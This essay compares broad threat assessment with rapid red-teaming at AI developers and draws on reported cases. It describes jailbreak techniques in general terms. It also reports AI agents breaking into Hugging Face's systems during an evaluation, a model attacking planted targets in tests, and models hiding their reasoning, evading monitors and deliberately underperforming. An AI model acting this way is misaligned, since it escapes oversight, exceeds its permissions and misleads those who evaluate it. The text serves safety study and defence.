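# Broad threat assessment and short-cycle red-teaming at AI developers

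## The two kinds of work and the choice between them

Companies that develop large AI models test them for ways people could use them to do serious harm. Much of this testing needs specialists, such as virologists or the security engineers whom firms hire to break into their own networks, and the release date limits their time with the finished model. A developer with, say, 2,000 expert hours before a release has to decide how to use them.

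Broad threat assessment and short-cycle red-teaming compete for a developer's resources. Broad threat assessment is analysis of what a model's capabilities could enable, for whom, how, and with what harm. It usually takes months or longer. Short-cycle red-teaming is adversarial testing over days or weeks to find particular ways to make a model or product fail, so that engineers can fix them. A developer can do both, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations of both models and safeguards at each stage of development. The developer still has to decide which kind of work to do first and how much effort to give each. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that red-teaming with outside experts takes a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may not be able to do it at scale.

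### The basic terms

A threat model lays out the steps by which a particular actor could use a particular capability to cause harm. Each step has to be specific enough that someone can check it and find it false. "A small criminal group with little programming skill uses the model to take over a hospital's network and extorts money from the hospital" meets that standard, while "AI could help hackers" is too vague. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two ways to build a threat model in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might help to cause it, or start from what models can do and project how people might misuse them.

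A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. A tester might give the model a deliberately flawed program on an isolated computer and count how often the model breaks in. Uplift is how much access to the model increases an actor's chance of success or reduces the time they need. If beginners need two days for a task with a search engine and four hours with the model, the difference is uplift.

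A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent the misuse of a model's capabilities. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening its inputs and outputs with a separate program called a classifier, and banning accounts. An exploit is a particular input or method that makes a model or its safeguards fail. A jailbreak is an exploit that gets around refusals, such as a fictional framing that gets the model to give an answer it would otherwise withhold.

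A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or security. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at that level if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which severe risks they track, how they test for them and what they do at each threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that helped originate the idea of such policies, found that twelve companies had one and that nine of the twelve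 included capability thresholds. Developers also revise these frameworks, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Breadth, object and length of cycle

Broad threat assessment and short-cycle red-teaming differ in three ways that people tend to conflate: whether the work covers many harms or looks for a single failure, whether it examines the underlying capability or the safeguard on top of it, and how long a round of work takes. An argument about one of these differences may have no bearing on the other two.

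The object of a test makes the most practical difference because it determines which version of the model the testers need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates "maximal capability evaluations" from "safeguard evaluations". Testers run capability evaluations before the safeguards are added, using whatever extra training and tools the attacker in the threat model could plausibly obtain. They run safeguard evaluations afterwards, mostly by crafting prompts, and repeat them whenever the model gains a tool or goes into a new product. Capability testers want a copy that hardly ever refuses, since refusals hide what the model can do, while safeguard testers want the version customers will get. Ahmad and colleagues note that findings from an early, unprotected version can be obsolete once the developer has added its mitigations.

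Frontier safety frameworks contain the same split. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes an "enabling capability threshold", which a model crosses when it could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards, from a later test of whether the model is acceptable to release with safeguards in place. Capability work alone can show whether a model has crossed the threshold, but not whether it is acceptable to release with safeguards.

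Whether a team is testing a model's capabilities or its safeguards does not determine how long the work takes. Comparing a new model's benchmark scores with its predecessor's is capability work, and it takes days. Other capability work lasts months but takes only a few hours a week. In 2023 Anthropic studied whether its model could help someone cause harm by biological means. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, this took six months and more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, or about six hours a week on a single domain of harm. Safeguard testing can be broad, as when a team looks for a jailbreak that works whatever the subject of the request, and it can also be very fast. A British government team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking tips in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers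 lurking in AI* (2026).

Within one project, Microsoft ran two rounds of testing that differed in all three respects, and it called both red-teaming. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 of the company's experts first probed the raw GPT-4 model to find as many risks as they could, without a fixed list. Later, during the development of Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, more than 50 experts tested it with its mitigations on, in weekly sprints that each covered priority features and risks. They used the list of risks from the first round to guide the sprints, and still found risks that were not on it.

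### Two meanings of "red team"

The term "red-teaming" comes from security work, where a red team plays the attacker. In AI it now covers almost any expert probing of a model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges "a lack of clarity" about the term, and its definition includes searching for harmful capabilities as well as harmful outputs. Ahmad and colleagues likewise list both discovering new risks and stress-testing mitigations among the purposes of red-teaming.

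The term "red team" can also cover work very different from searching for exploits, as it does at Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the team asked models to work out where photographs had been taken and to write guidance software for simulated drones. The best model located 6,000 outdoor photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres, against 151 kilometres for the top players of a geography game, though the comparison is rough because the images were different. These tests evaluate capabilities rather than ways to get round a refusal, and the photograph test is scored by distance. The team's use of the term goes back at least to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which applied it to testing for capabilities that bear on national security.

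Other teams use "red-teaming" in its narrower sense. The AI Security Institute is the British government body behind the six-hour break-in. Its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, describes a Misuse sub-team that stress-tests safeguards, researches new attacks on them and passes its findings to developers and officials. A developer that reports spending heavily on "red-teaming" may therefore be funding either kind of work.

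### One model, assessed broadly

Tern is a hypothetical model that writes software well and has turned out to be good at finding flaws in other people's code. Its developer plans to sell it as a coding assistant in two months.

A broad assessment begins with who would gain. A state intelligence service already employs people who can do what Tern does, so Tern would mostly save it time. Tern could do more for criminals with little skill. The analysts break an extortion attack into steps: get one employee to open a malicious file, use that employee's machine to take over the whole network, lock the data, and collect the money. The experts they consult think most beginners fail at taking over the network. The threat model now includes an actor, a capability and a harm, as well as the step where Tern would matter.

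To turn this into a test, the analysts can draw on the methods in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which range from those that need few resources to those that need many. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with older ones on standard benchmarks. Analysts can use it to clear a model that scores below one already judged safe without safeguards, or about the same as a model with adequate safeguards that the new model will share. However, benchmarks are only loosely related to real attacks. Cyber benchmarks often consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a purpose-built program to find a hidden string. Tern beats every earlier model on these benchmarks, so the analysts cannot clear it this way.

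A bottleneck assessment tests the specific ability that experts believe is holding attackers back. Here the testers put a copy of Tern that seldom refuses on one machine in a practice network, see whether it can gain control of the rest, and compare its results with those of human professionals. If Tern falls well short of them, the bottleneck probably still holds attackers back. Attacks may still succeed, though, if the experts picked the wrong step, if next year's tools get the same model past the bottleneck, or if an attacker combines Tern with another model that is strong where Tern is weak. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that such an assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks from when the testers receive the model. That estimate excludes deciding what to test, which is much of the slow work.

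A threat simulation assessment acts out a large part of the chain. The developer could recruit forty beginners and have them attack a mock hospital network, half with Tern and half with a search engine. Suppose six of the twenty with Tern succeed, and two of the twenty without it. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, but chance alone could produce that gap in groups this small. The Frontier Model Forum therefore asks for adequate samples and advises caution with negative results. It also notes that these studies may be too expensive to repeat for every model, and that their organisers remove obstacles a real attacker would face, such as getting equipment. Real programmes often combine the methods. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) ranged from single capture-the-flag puzzles to simulations of complex networks.

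Uplift is still not harm. To get closer, the analysts can multiply it by other quantities, an approach that the Frontier Model Forum outlines while noting that no method has general agreement. In a simple version,

extra attacks per year = *N* × *a* × *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

where *N* is the number of groups that might try, *a* the share that do try in a given year, *p*₁ and *p*₀ the chances of success with and without the model's help, and *s* the share of those groups that get the help despite the safeguards. With 2,000 groups, 5% of them trying, and the 20-point uplift taken at face value, Tern without safeguards (*s* = 1) adds 20 successful attacks a year. If the safeguards let one group in ten through, it adds two. Every one of these inputs is a guess or a noisy measurement, and the sum is useful mainly for showing which of them matter.

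### The same model, red-teamed

The broad assessment provides no information about *s*. To learn about *s*, the developer needs people to attack the product as customers will use it, with Tern's refusals, classifier and account monitoring all switched on. They test whether it can be made to give the help that the assessment identified as a concern.

On the third day, say, a tester finds that Tern declines to help with moving through a network but agrees when the request comes with paperwork for an authorised security test. The tester records the exact exchange, an engineer adjusts the classifier, and the tester tries again with variations. After two weeks the team has found eleven exploits that anyone on the staff can reproduce, and the engineers have closed nine.

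Those exploits prove that *s* is above zero but do not measure it. The team cannot count the exploits it missed, and real attackers may be less patient than the testers or much more patient. A jailbreak that works on any request and spreads online could push *s* towards 1 for everyone at once. The red team also cannot tell from an exploit alone how much it matters. If Tern's advice on networks is no better than a textbook's, an attacker who extracts it gains little.

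The two kinds of work go to different readers. The broad assessment produces a written threat model, test results and an estimate of uplift for the executives who decide whether Tern has crossed a threshold, what safeguards it needs and who may use it. It can change a decision long before there is a product to attack. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards during development at that level, whatever the plans for release. Help Net Security reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet its tighter security rules.

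A red team's list of exploits goes first to the engineers who maintain the safeguards. It can change what they fix this week, and if the exploits are serious enough, it can lead the developer to delay a launch or remove a feature. The AI Security Institute says that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and that its work with developers led to concrete mitigations. The list can also be useful after the vulnerabilities are fixed. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI used red-teamers' prompts for its image generator DALL-E 3 as seeds for automated tests, which it can rerun on later versions with little effort.

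There are three main views on where the 2,000 hours should go. One is that broad work should come first, because a developer that has not worked out which harms matter cannot tell which exploits are worth finding. Another is that red-teaming should come first, because an exploit is a demonstrated fault that an engineer can fix now, while an estimate of future harm may be wrong. The third is that broad work should direct the red-teaming. Analysts would pick the testers' targets from the threat model and revise it when the testers find something it left out.

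## The case for broad threat assessment

Four arguments support putting broad threat assessment first, and most of them are spread across developers' own policies and safety reports. They concern how to rank exploits, how long safeguards take to build, harms that need no exploit, and what test writers overlook.

### Ranking exploits

As with Tern, testers cannot tell from an exploit alone how much harm it could do. A developer that wants to fix the worst exploits first therefore needs a threat model that identifies which capabilities matter, to which attackers and at which step.

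OpenAI worked in this order on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI's analysts profiled likely attackers and traced how they could cause severe harm. They separated long campaigns, in which attackers combine several skills to spy on or disrupt their targets, from everyday abuse such as phishing. They concluded that severe cyber risk comes from whole campaigns rather than single actions. From this they drew up a taxonomy that sorts requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, where "dual use" means that defenders and attackers need the same help.

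The red-teamers then worked within that taxonomy. In one campaign they spent 2,151 hours looking for prompts and answers that OpenAI's monitoring model should have blocked but let through. They filed 279 reports and found 132 genuine misses, which counted only if two expert labellers agreed. The misses could be counted only because the taxonomy defined what a miss was.

This argument shows that testers need some threat model, but not that they need months of analysis before they start. An experienced security engineer can often see at once that working attack code matters more than a general explanation. Some exploits also rank high under any threat model, such as a jailbreak that works on every subject and so exposes whatever dangerous capability the model has. The argument is stronger in fields such as virology, where a person who is good at jailbreaks may be unable to tell whether the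 model's answer is correct.

### Lead time

The second argument is about timing, and it has three premises:

1. The safeguards and security that a dangerous capability calls for take months to build.
2. The capability can arrive within months of its first clear signs.
3. A red team can attack a safeguard only after someone has built it.

If all three hold, a developer has to start building based on a forecast of what its models will soon be able to do, and red-teaming its current products will not provide that forecast.

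OpenAI's two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, are a well-documented example. The company defines High as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High.

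OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before any model came near these capability levels, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". By 10 December it was planning as though each new model could reach that level.

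GPT-5.3-Codex followed eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, and was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cyber. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was at High, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. The safeguards, which OpenAI describes as the product of a months-long effort, included refusal training, a two-stage monitor, penalties that build up against an account, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions. Red-teamers had been attacking the monitor since December, with older models standing in for the new one. If OpenAI had waited for the new model's test scores, it would have started building the monitor when the model was almost ready to ship.

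The step from High to Critical took just under seven months. On 7 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its initial conclusion.

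By then OpenAI needed protection against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. It had strengthened its safeguards against malicious users with each launch since February. It added classifiers that analyze a model's internal activity, monitoring that covers more of a high-risk user's history, and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

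Astra's own actions made changes inside OpenAI necessary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the systems where Astra runs, encryption of saved copies, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power spent on running the models).

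This history supports the premise that safeguards take months to develop. Few of these measures could have gone from an idea to a tested system in 27 days. But OpenAI was not fully ready, since on 18 August its pause on Astra work was still holding up a significant number of training and evaluation jobs.

An accident also prompted some of the precautions that, according to the argument, forecasts should prompt. That summer, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it hardened the systems on which it trains and tests models.

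OpenAI had described a closely related risk in February, when the GPT-5.3-Codex system card warned that strong cyber skill could remove a bottleneck for a model inclined to copy itself outside the company or sabotage research. The card also acknowledged that OpenAI monitored internal use after the fact and could not prevent harm that way. So the company had months of notice and still had to stop work to put the controls in place. Strategic warning in governments can fail in the same way. The lead-time argument holds only if a developer starts building controls when its analysts warn of a risk.

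### Harm without an exploit

Some routes to harm leave every safeguard working as designed, so a developer that had fixed every exploit would still be exposed to them.

One such route is a series of permitted requests that together help an attacker. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition" and describes it as under-studied. Suppose an attacker asks Tern for a script that lists the machines on a network, then for help with a login error, and a week later for a fast way to copy files. Network administrators ask for the same things every day. A red-teamer would not record any of these answers as an exploit, yet together they provide much of what an intrusion requires.

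A case from Anthropic's misuse investigations comes close to this pattern. According to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*, a classifier on Anthropic's Claude model blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller serving dozens of life scientists, banned the accounts and helped take down the service. The operator returned within days, and within weeks Claude was helping edit write-ups of the same work, now described in more innocent language. The case is mixed evidence, because returning under a new identity is itself a way around a safeguard. But Claude's later help was ordinary editing, and Anthropic could not be sure what the research was for.

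Attackers can also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring or account bans and can train away its refusals. Attacking the product through its ordinary interface doesn't test how well the developer guards the weights.

A model can also act without authority when nobody has asked it to do harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The setting was artificial, but no jailbreak was needed to produce the behaviour.

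Red-teamers could play the patient attacker, the thief or the disobedient model, as some proposals suggest, but someone has to notice that a route exists before a tester can try it. OpenAI, for example, built its test with planted targets after agents had broken into a real company.

### What the test-writer left out

A red team's results cover only what the team thought to try. If its members share a background, an employer and a view of which harms are serious, they are likely to overlook the same things. Repeating the same tests will not reveal what they missed. Broad assessment starts by asking who might want to cause harm and how they might do it, so it can identify a category of threat that nobody has tested.

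This is a good argument for looking widely, but it also applies to threat assessments, because their authors decide what to include. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The company later decided that this ranking of risks had left too much out.

The industry's shared assessments have similar gaps. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' frameworks agree on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattack; and dangerous autonomous behaviour. That list omits conventional weapons and mass surveillance. Outside reviewers might catch such omissions, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI only 25% on third-party validation, because an internal group approves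 its threat models. The paper recommends an explicit commitment to outside validation. Broad assessments look for risks in more places, but they may not prove accurate.

### Anthropic's tests of targeting and weapons work

In September 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published evaluations in two of the areas outside that consensus. Anthropic reasoned that cyber and biological misuse were already among the best-studied risks, while most modern conflict is conventional. Locating a person from scraps of information and writing software that steers a weapon both used to require scarce experts. On this view, much of people's protection from being located comes from the cost of an analyst's time rather than from secrecy, and a model that does the analyst's work cheaply removes that protection.

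Anthropic also had evidence of actual misuse. Its companion report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a consultant for Mali's security authorities who used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers on people from mobile-phone data. In China, an intelligence office for religious affairs replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* reports that a group in northern Yemen used Claude on software for a guided rocket and a planned long-range missile. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests.

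The targeting evaluations had three parts. The first used 200 tasks built from invented social media posts about two fictional protest movements. Models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort people by how much they would interest an investigator. Claude Mythos Preview did best on both. It took about 11 minutes to assess a typical sample of 37,000 words, which a person would need about two and a half hours just to read. The posts were repetitive and somewhat unnatural, so Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models rather than a measure of performance in real investigations.

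The second part was the photograph test described earlier. The third used a week of real, anonymised posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users in 2010, and the models had to estimate where each user lived. Anthropic checked that the models had not memorised the dataset. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something specific, such as a street or a student residence. Another 17 had revealed their location through clues such as dialect, local television and transport lines. Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck.

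In the weapons tests, models wrote flight software for a simulated drone, watched it fly, revised the code and tried again within a fixed number of flights. The tasks were to steer the drone to a vehicle, to drop a load on a target, and to reach a destination when the satellite positioning signal was missing or false. The table gives some results. Kimi K3 is an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run.

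| Test | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs, median error | 37 km (Mythos Preview) | 385 km | 151 km, top geography-game players |
| Locating homes from posts, median error | 20.1 km (Mythos Preview) | 26.4 km | 727 km, always guessing New York |
| Steering to a vehicle, hits across all settings | 20% (Opus 5) | 1.6% | No human figure |
| Dropping a load on a weaving target in gusting wind, flights close enough | 28% (Opus 5) | Almost none | No human figure |

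The models did much worse on harder tasks. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of launches, but no model could reliably hit camouflaged or evasive ones. When the positioning signal disappeared, Opus 5 brought about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination. No model succeeded in the hardest setting with false signals.

The evidence comparing the models with humans is limited. Only the photograph test has human scores, and the players saw different images from the models and could look around the scene. Anthropic also did not measure uplift. The company argues that the weapons results are a lower bound because the models worked without the internet or a human partner. That is plausible for software, but a real group would also need materials, manufacturing and field tests. Problems with these can stop a project even when its code is good, and Anthropic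 expects them to remain important constraints for now.

Alongside this work, Anthropic introduced new classifiers to detect and block requests related to weapons development, after finding misuse of Claude in that field. It does not attribute the decision to the evaluation scores.

### Capability and intent

Intelligence analysts traditionally judge a threat by an adversary's capabilities and intentions. Some writers on AI argue that assessments of AI systems should be based on capability alone, because a model's apparent aims can change with its situation and its developer has no reliable way to read them. They think it is safer to plan for what the model could do, since capability can at least be tested.

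There is good evidence that a model's aims are hard to determine. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. These results concern what Astra can hide and are not evidence that it is hiding anything. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

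The same results also complicate the argument, because they make capability harder to measure. A model that can underperform on purpose can appear safe in a capability test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, even when its instructions gave it no reason to. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This stops refusals from hiding a capability but does not catch deliberate wrong answers, so capability tests still depend to some degree on the model trying to answer correctly.

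Developers can sometimes infer users' intent quite well, though this is hardest in research. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon "in a comic book kind of way". But a user based in China changed a simulation of attacks on air defences so that it contained 12 real targets in Taiwan, which is good evidence of intent that analysts should not ignore.

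Capability alone also cannot show which threats are likely. In the sum for Tern, a capability evaluation helps estimate, at most, the change in an attacker's chance of success. How many groups there are and what share of them will try depend on people's motives and resources. Anthropic's misuse cases did not follow its capability scores. Mythos models led every targeting test, yet the only misuse case involving one was attempted distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. The spying and weapons cases all used other Claude models. Stronger safeguards on Mythos may explain part of this, but investigators who relied on a ranking of models by test score would still have focused on the wrong models.

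Capability is a better guide than evidence of intent to which defences a developer should start building, because a developer that waits for such evidence may not have enough time left to build them. But capability doesn't help much in deciding which of many possible threats to work on next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that OpenAI tracks an area only if it can also identify a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.

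### Assessments that lead to decisions

A practical objection to all this is that broad assessments produce long documents and no decisions.

Anthropic's case is only a partial answer to this. Anthropic did decide to use classifiers against weapons work, a threat outside the industry's usual list. However, what investigators saw in actual accounts prompted that decision, and the capability evaluations mostly showed how far the problem might grow. The investigators' work was also broad, since they asked who was using Claude for harm and how. In another project, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis suggested that how attackers organise their work distinguishes high-risk from low-risk attackers better than their technical skill does. Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its detection to cover these warning signs.

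OpenAI's experience with Astra is a stronger answer. The company had decided in advance what a Critical model would require, so its finding about Astra's capability led it to pause work, tighten security and restrict access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this "if-then" structure for risks that have not yet appeared, because it guards against building safeguards too early or too late. Anthropic's September post gives no score on the targeting or weapons tests that would trigger a new safeguard, a delay or a limit on access.

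## The case for short-cycle red-teaming

A broad assessment leads to a decision only if someone has settled in advance what each result would require, but engineers can usually act on a red team's finding without such a plan. If a tester gets Tern to help with an intrusion that its safeguards should have blocked, the engineers who maintain those safeguards already know what they have to change. People who would put red-teaming first also argue that testers find problems no analyst had listed, test the barrier that matters most once a model is dangerous, and learn within days whether a fix has worked.

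### Faults with an owner

A red-team finding is harder to dispute than an estimate of future harm. People can argue about every assumption in the estimate, but with the finding they can rerun the exchange in which the product did what it should have refused to do. The fault also belongs to a particular team. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes this arrangement at Microsoft, where the AI Red Team only looks for risks and the teams that build the products have the resources to fix them.

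By October 2024 the red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Some were bare models, and others were applications that connect a model to databases and other tools. In one service that uses AI to process video, the testers found an outdated video component with a well-known type of flaw, which might have let an attacker reach internal resources and gain extra privileges. The service's engineers installed a secure version and isolated the component from the network. A team can decide to repair such a flaw without estimating how many attackers would try to exploit it.

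Findings about harmful content are easier to dispute than findings about conventional security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity, whereas a model may give a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time. Testers may not know why the model gave the harmful answer or how often it will recur, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful at all. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss with a female secretary would have been weak evidence of bias.

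### How a round runs

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs a round of red-teaming with outside experts. The company first chooses which subjects to test, based on early test results, past policy problems and the product's expected uses, and recruits people who know those subjects. It tries to start each subject by asking what could go wrong, who would cause it and who would be harmed. For GPT-4, its priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour by the model. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. OpenAI's staff usually make the first selection of subjects because they have seen the early results, and the outside testers then refine or widen it.

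Next the company chooses which version of the model the testers will get. A version without mitigations shows the underlying risks, but if it has not had its later training, it may be hard to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. A version with some protections lets testers attack those, though it may lack measures such as account enforcement. Only the released product has every protection, and customers are already using it by then.

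The testers also need instructions. OpenAI tells them what the model can do, which safeguards it has, which risks to prioritize and how to report their findings. Testers looking for unknown risks get a loose brief, while those checking a known threat may get set subjects and a fixed format. The interface also affects the results. Testers with programmatic access can run prompts automatically, while those using the ordinary product see what customers will see.

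Each tester records the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they have to consider writing one or changing how they want the model to behave. During tests of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, red-teamers found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. This raised the risk of impersonation and was also a fault in the product. OpenAI wanted the model to use only its preset voices, so it used the red-teamers' data to build protections and a test that detects any other voice.

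Finally, the staff turn selected findings into repeatable tests. To build the DALL-E 3 tests mentioned earlier, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts modelled on the testers' originals. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused each prompt or rewritten it acceptably.

Ahmad and colleagues admit several limits of red-teaming. Products change, so findings go out of date. Testers who think like attackers and read harmful material can be harmed psychologically. A newly found jailbreak can help real attackers if it leaks, and early access to a model can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. That shortage weakens the claim that demonstrations are hard to dispute.

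### Failures that nobody had listed

Analysts can write tests only for harms that someone has thought of, but testers with an open brief may find others. GPT-4's red-teamers discovered that the model could encode and decode text, and OpenAI then tested whether it could encode a message that another model could read. Ahmad and colleagues also count GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices as a newly discovered risk. Microsoft's Bing Chat testers also went beyond their initial list.

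Microsoft's red team regards finding new kinds of harm as the main difference between its work and benchmark testing, since benchmarks measure harms that people already understand. In one operation, the team asked whether a more persuasive model could help automate fraud. It got a leading model to pursue a scammer's goal and connected it to ordinary speech software, creating a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The team showed that someone could build such a system, but not how many people it would fool.

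Testers exploring in this way still need at least a rough idea of the harm they are looking for. The first of the eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from red-teaming at Microsoft is to start from a possible harm and work back to the attacks that could cause it. They advise testers to consider both what a system can do and where people will use it. For example, there is no point in attacking a small model with encoded instructions it cannot understand, and a model can do more damage when summarising patients' records than when writing stories.

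Who the testers are also affects what they find. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) discuss the criticism that in-house teams are too alike and favour the developer's categories of harm over those users might choose. They propose involving the public. In 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped run an exercise open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. A separate exercise with a Singapore government agency tested for bias across nine countries and languages, and produced data for new benchmarks. However, more testers will not necessarily find more serious faults. For example, one of the three tasks in the American exercise was to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

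### The barrier in use

Developers can rarely remove a dangerous capability once a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that filtering all the relevant material out of the training data would also remove knowledge that doctors and security engineers need. Researchers have tried to make trained models "unlearn" particular skills, but modest retraining may restore them. Developers therefore rely more on protections they apply after deployment. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes safeguards as the main barrier between the highest-risk capabilities and people who want to misuse them. On this argument, a weakness in the safeguards is a risk today, whereas much of what broad assessments describe may never happen.

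The calculation for Tern shows why this is persuasive. The number of criminal groups and the share that try an attack are mostly outside the developer's control, and training has largely fixed how much Tern can help them. But the developer can change *s*, the share of groups that get help despite the safeguards, within days. Because the calculation multiplies these quantities, cutting *s* from 10% to 5% would halve the expected number of extra attacks, from two a year to one.

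Safeguards also have measurable gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the system monitoring conversations with its GPT-5.6 models caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Ordinary traffic contains fewer hard cases, and the models' own refusals add further protection.

The argument applies only after capability evaluators have established that the model has the capability, and only if attackers use the developer's service rather than a stolen copy of the weights.

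### Feedback within days

When engineers say that a classifier blocks a certain kind of request, a red team can test that prediction the same week, whereas forecasts about attackers may take years to check. Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles, on its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues prefer such cycles to a single round partly because a repair can introduce new risks.

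OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 illustrates one red-teaming cycle. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse across many prohibited requests. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack succeeded on none.

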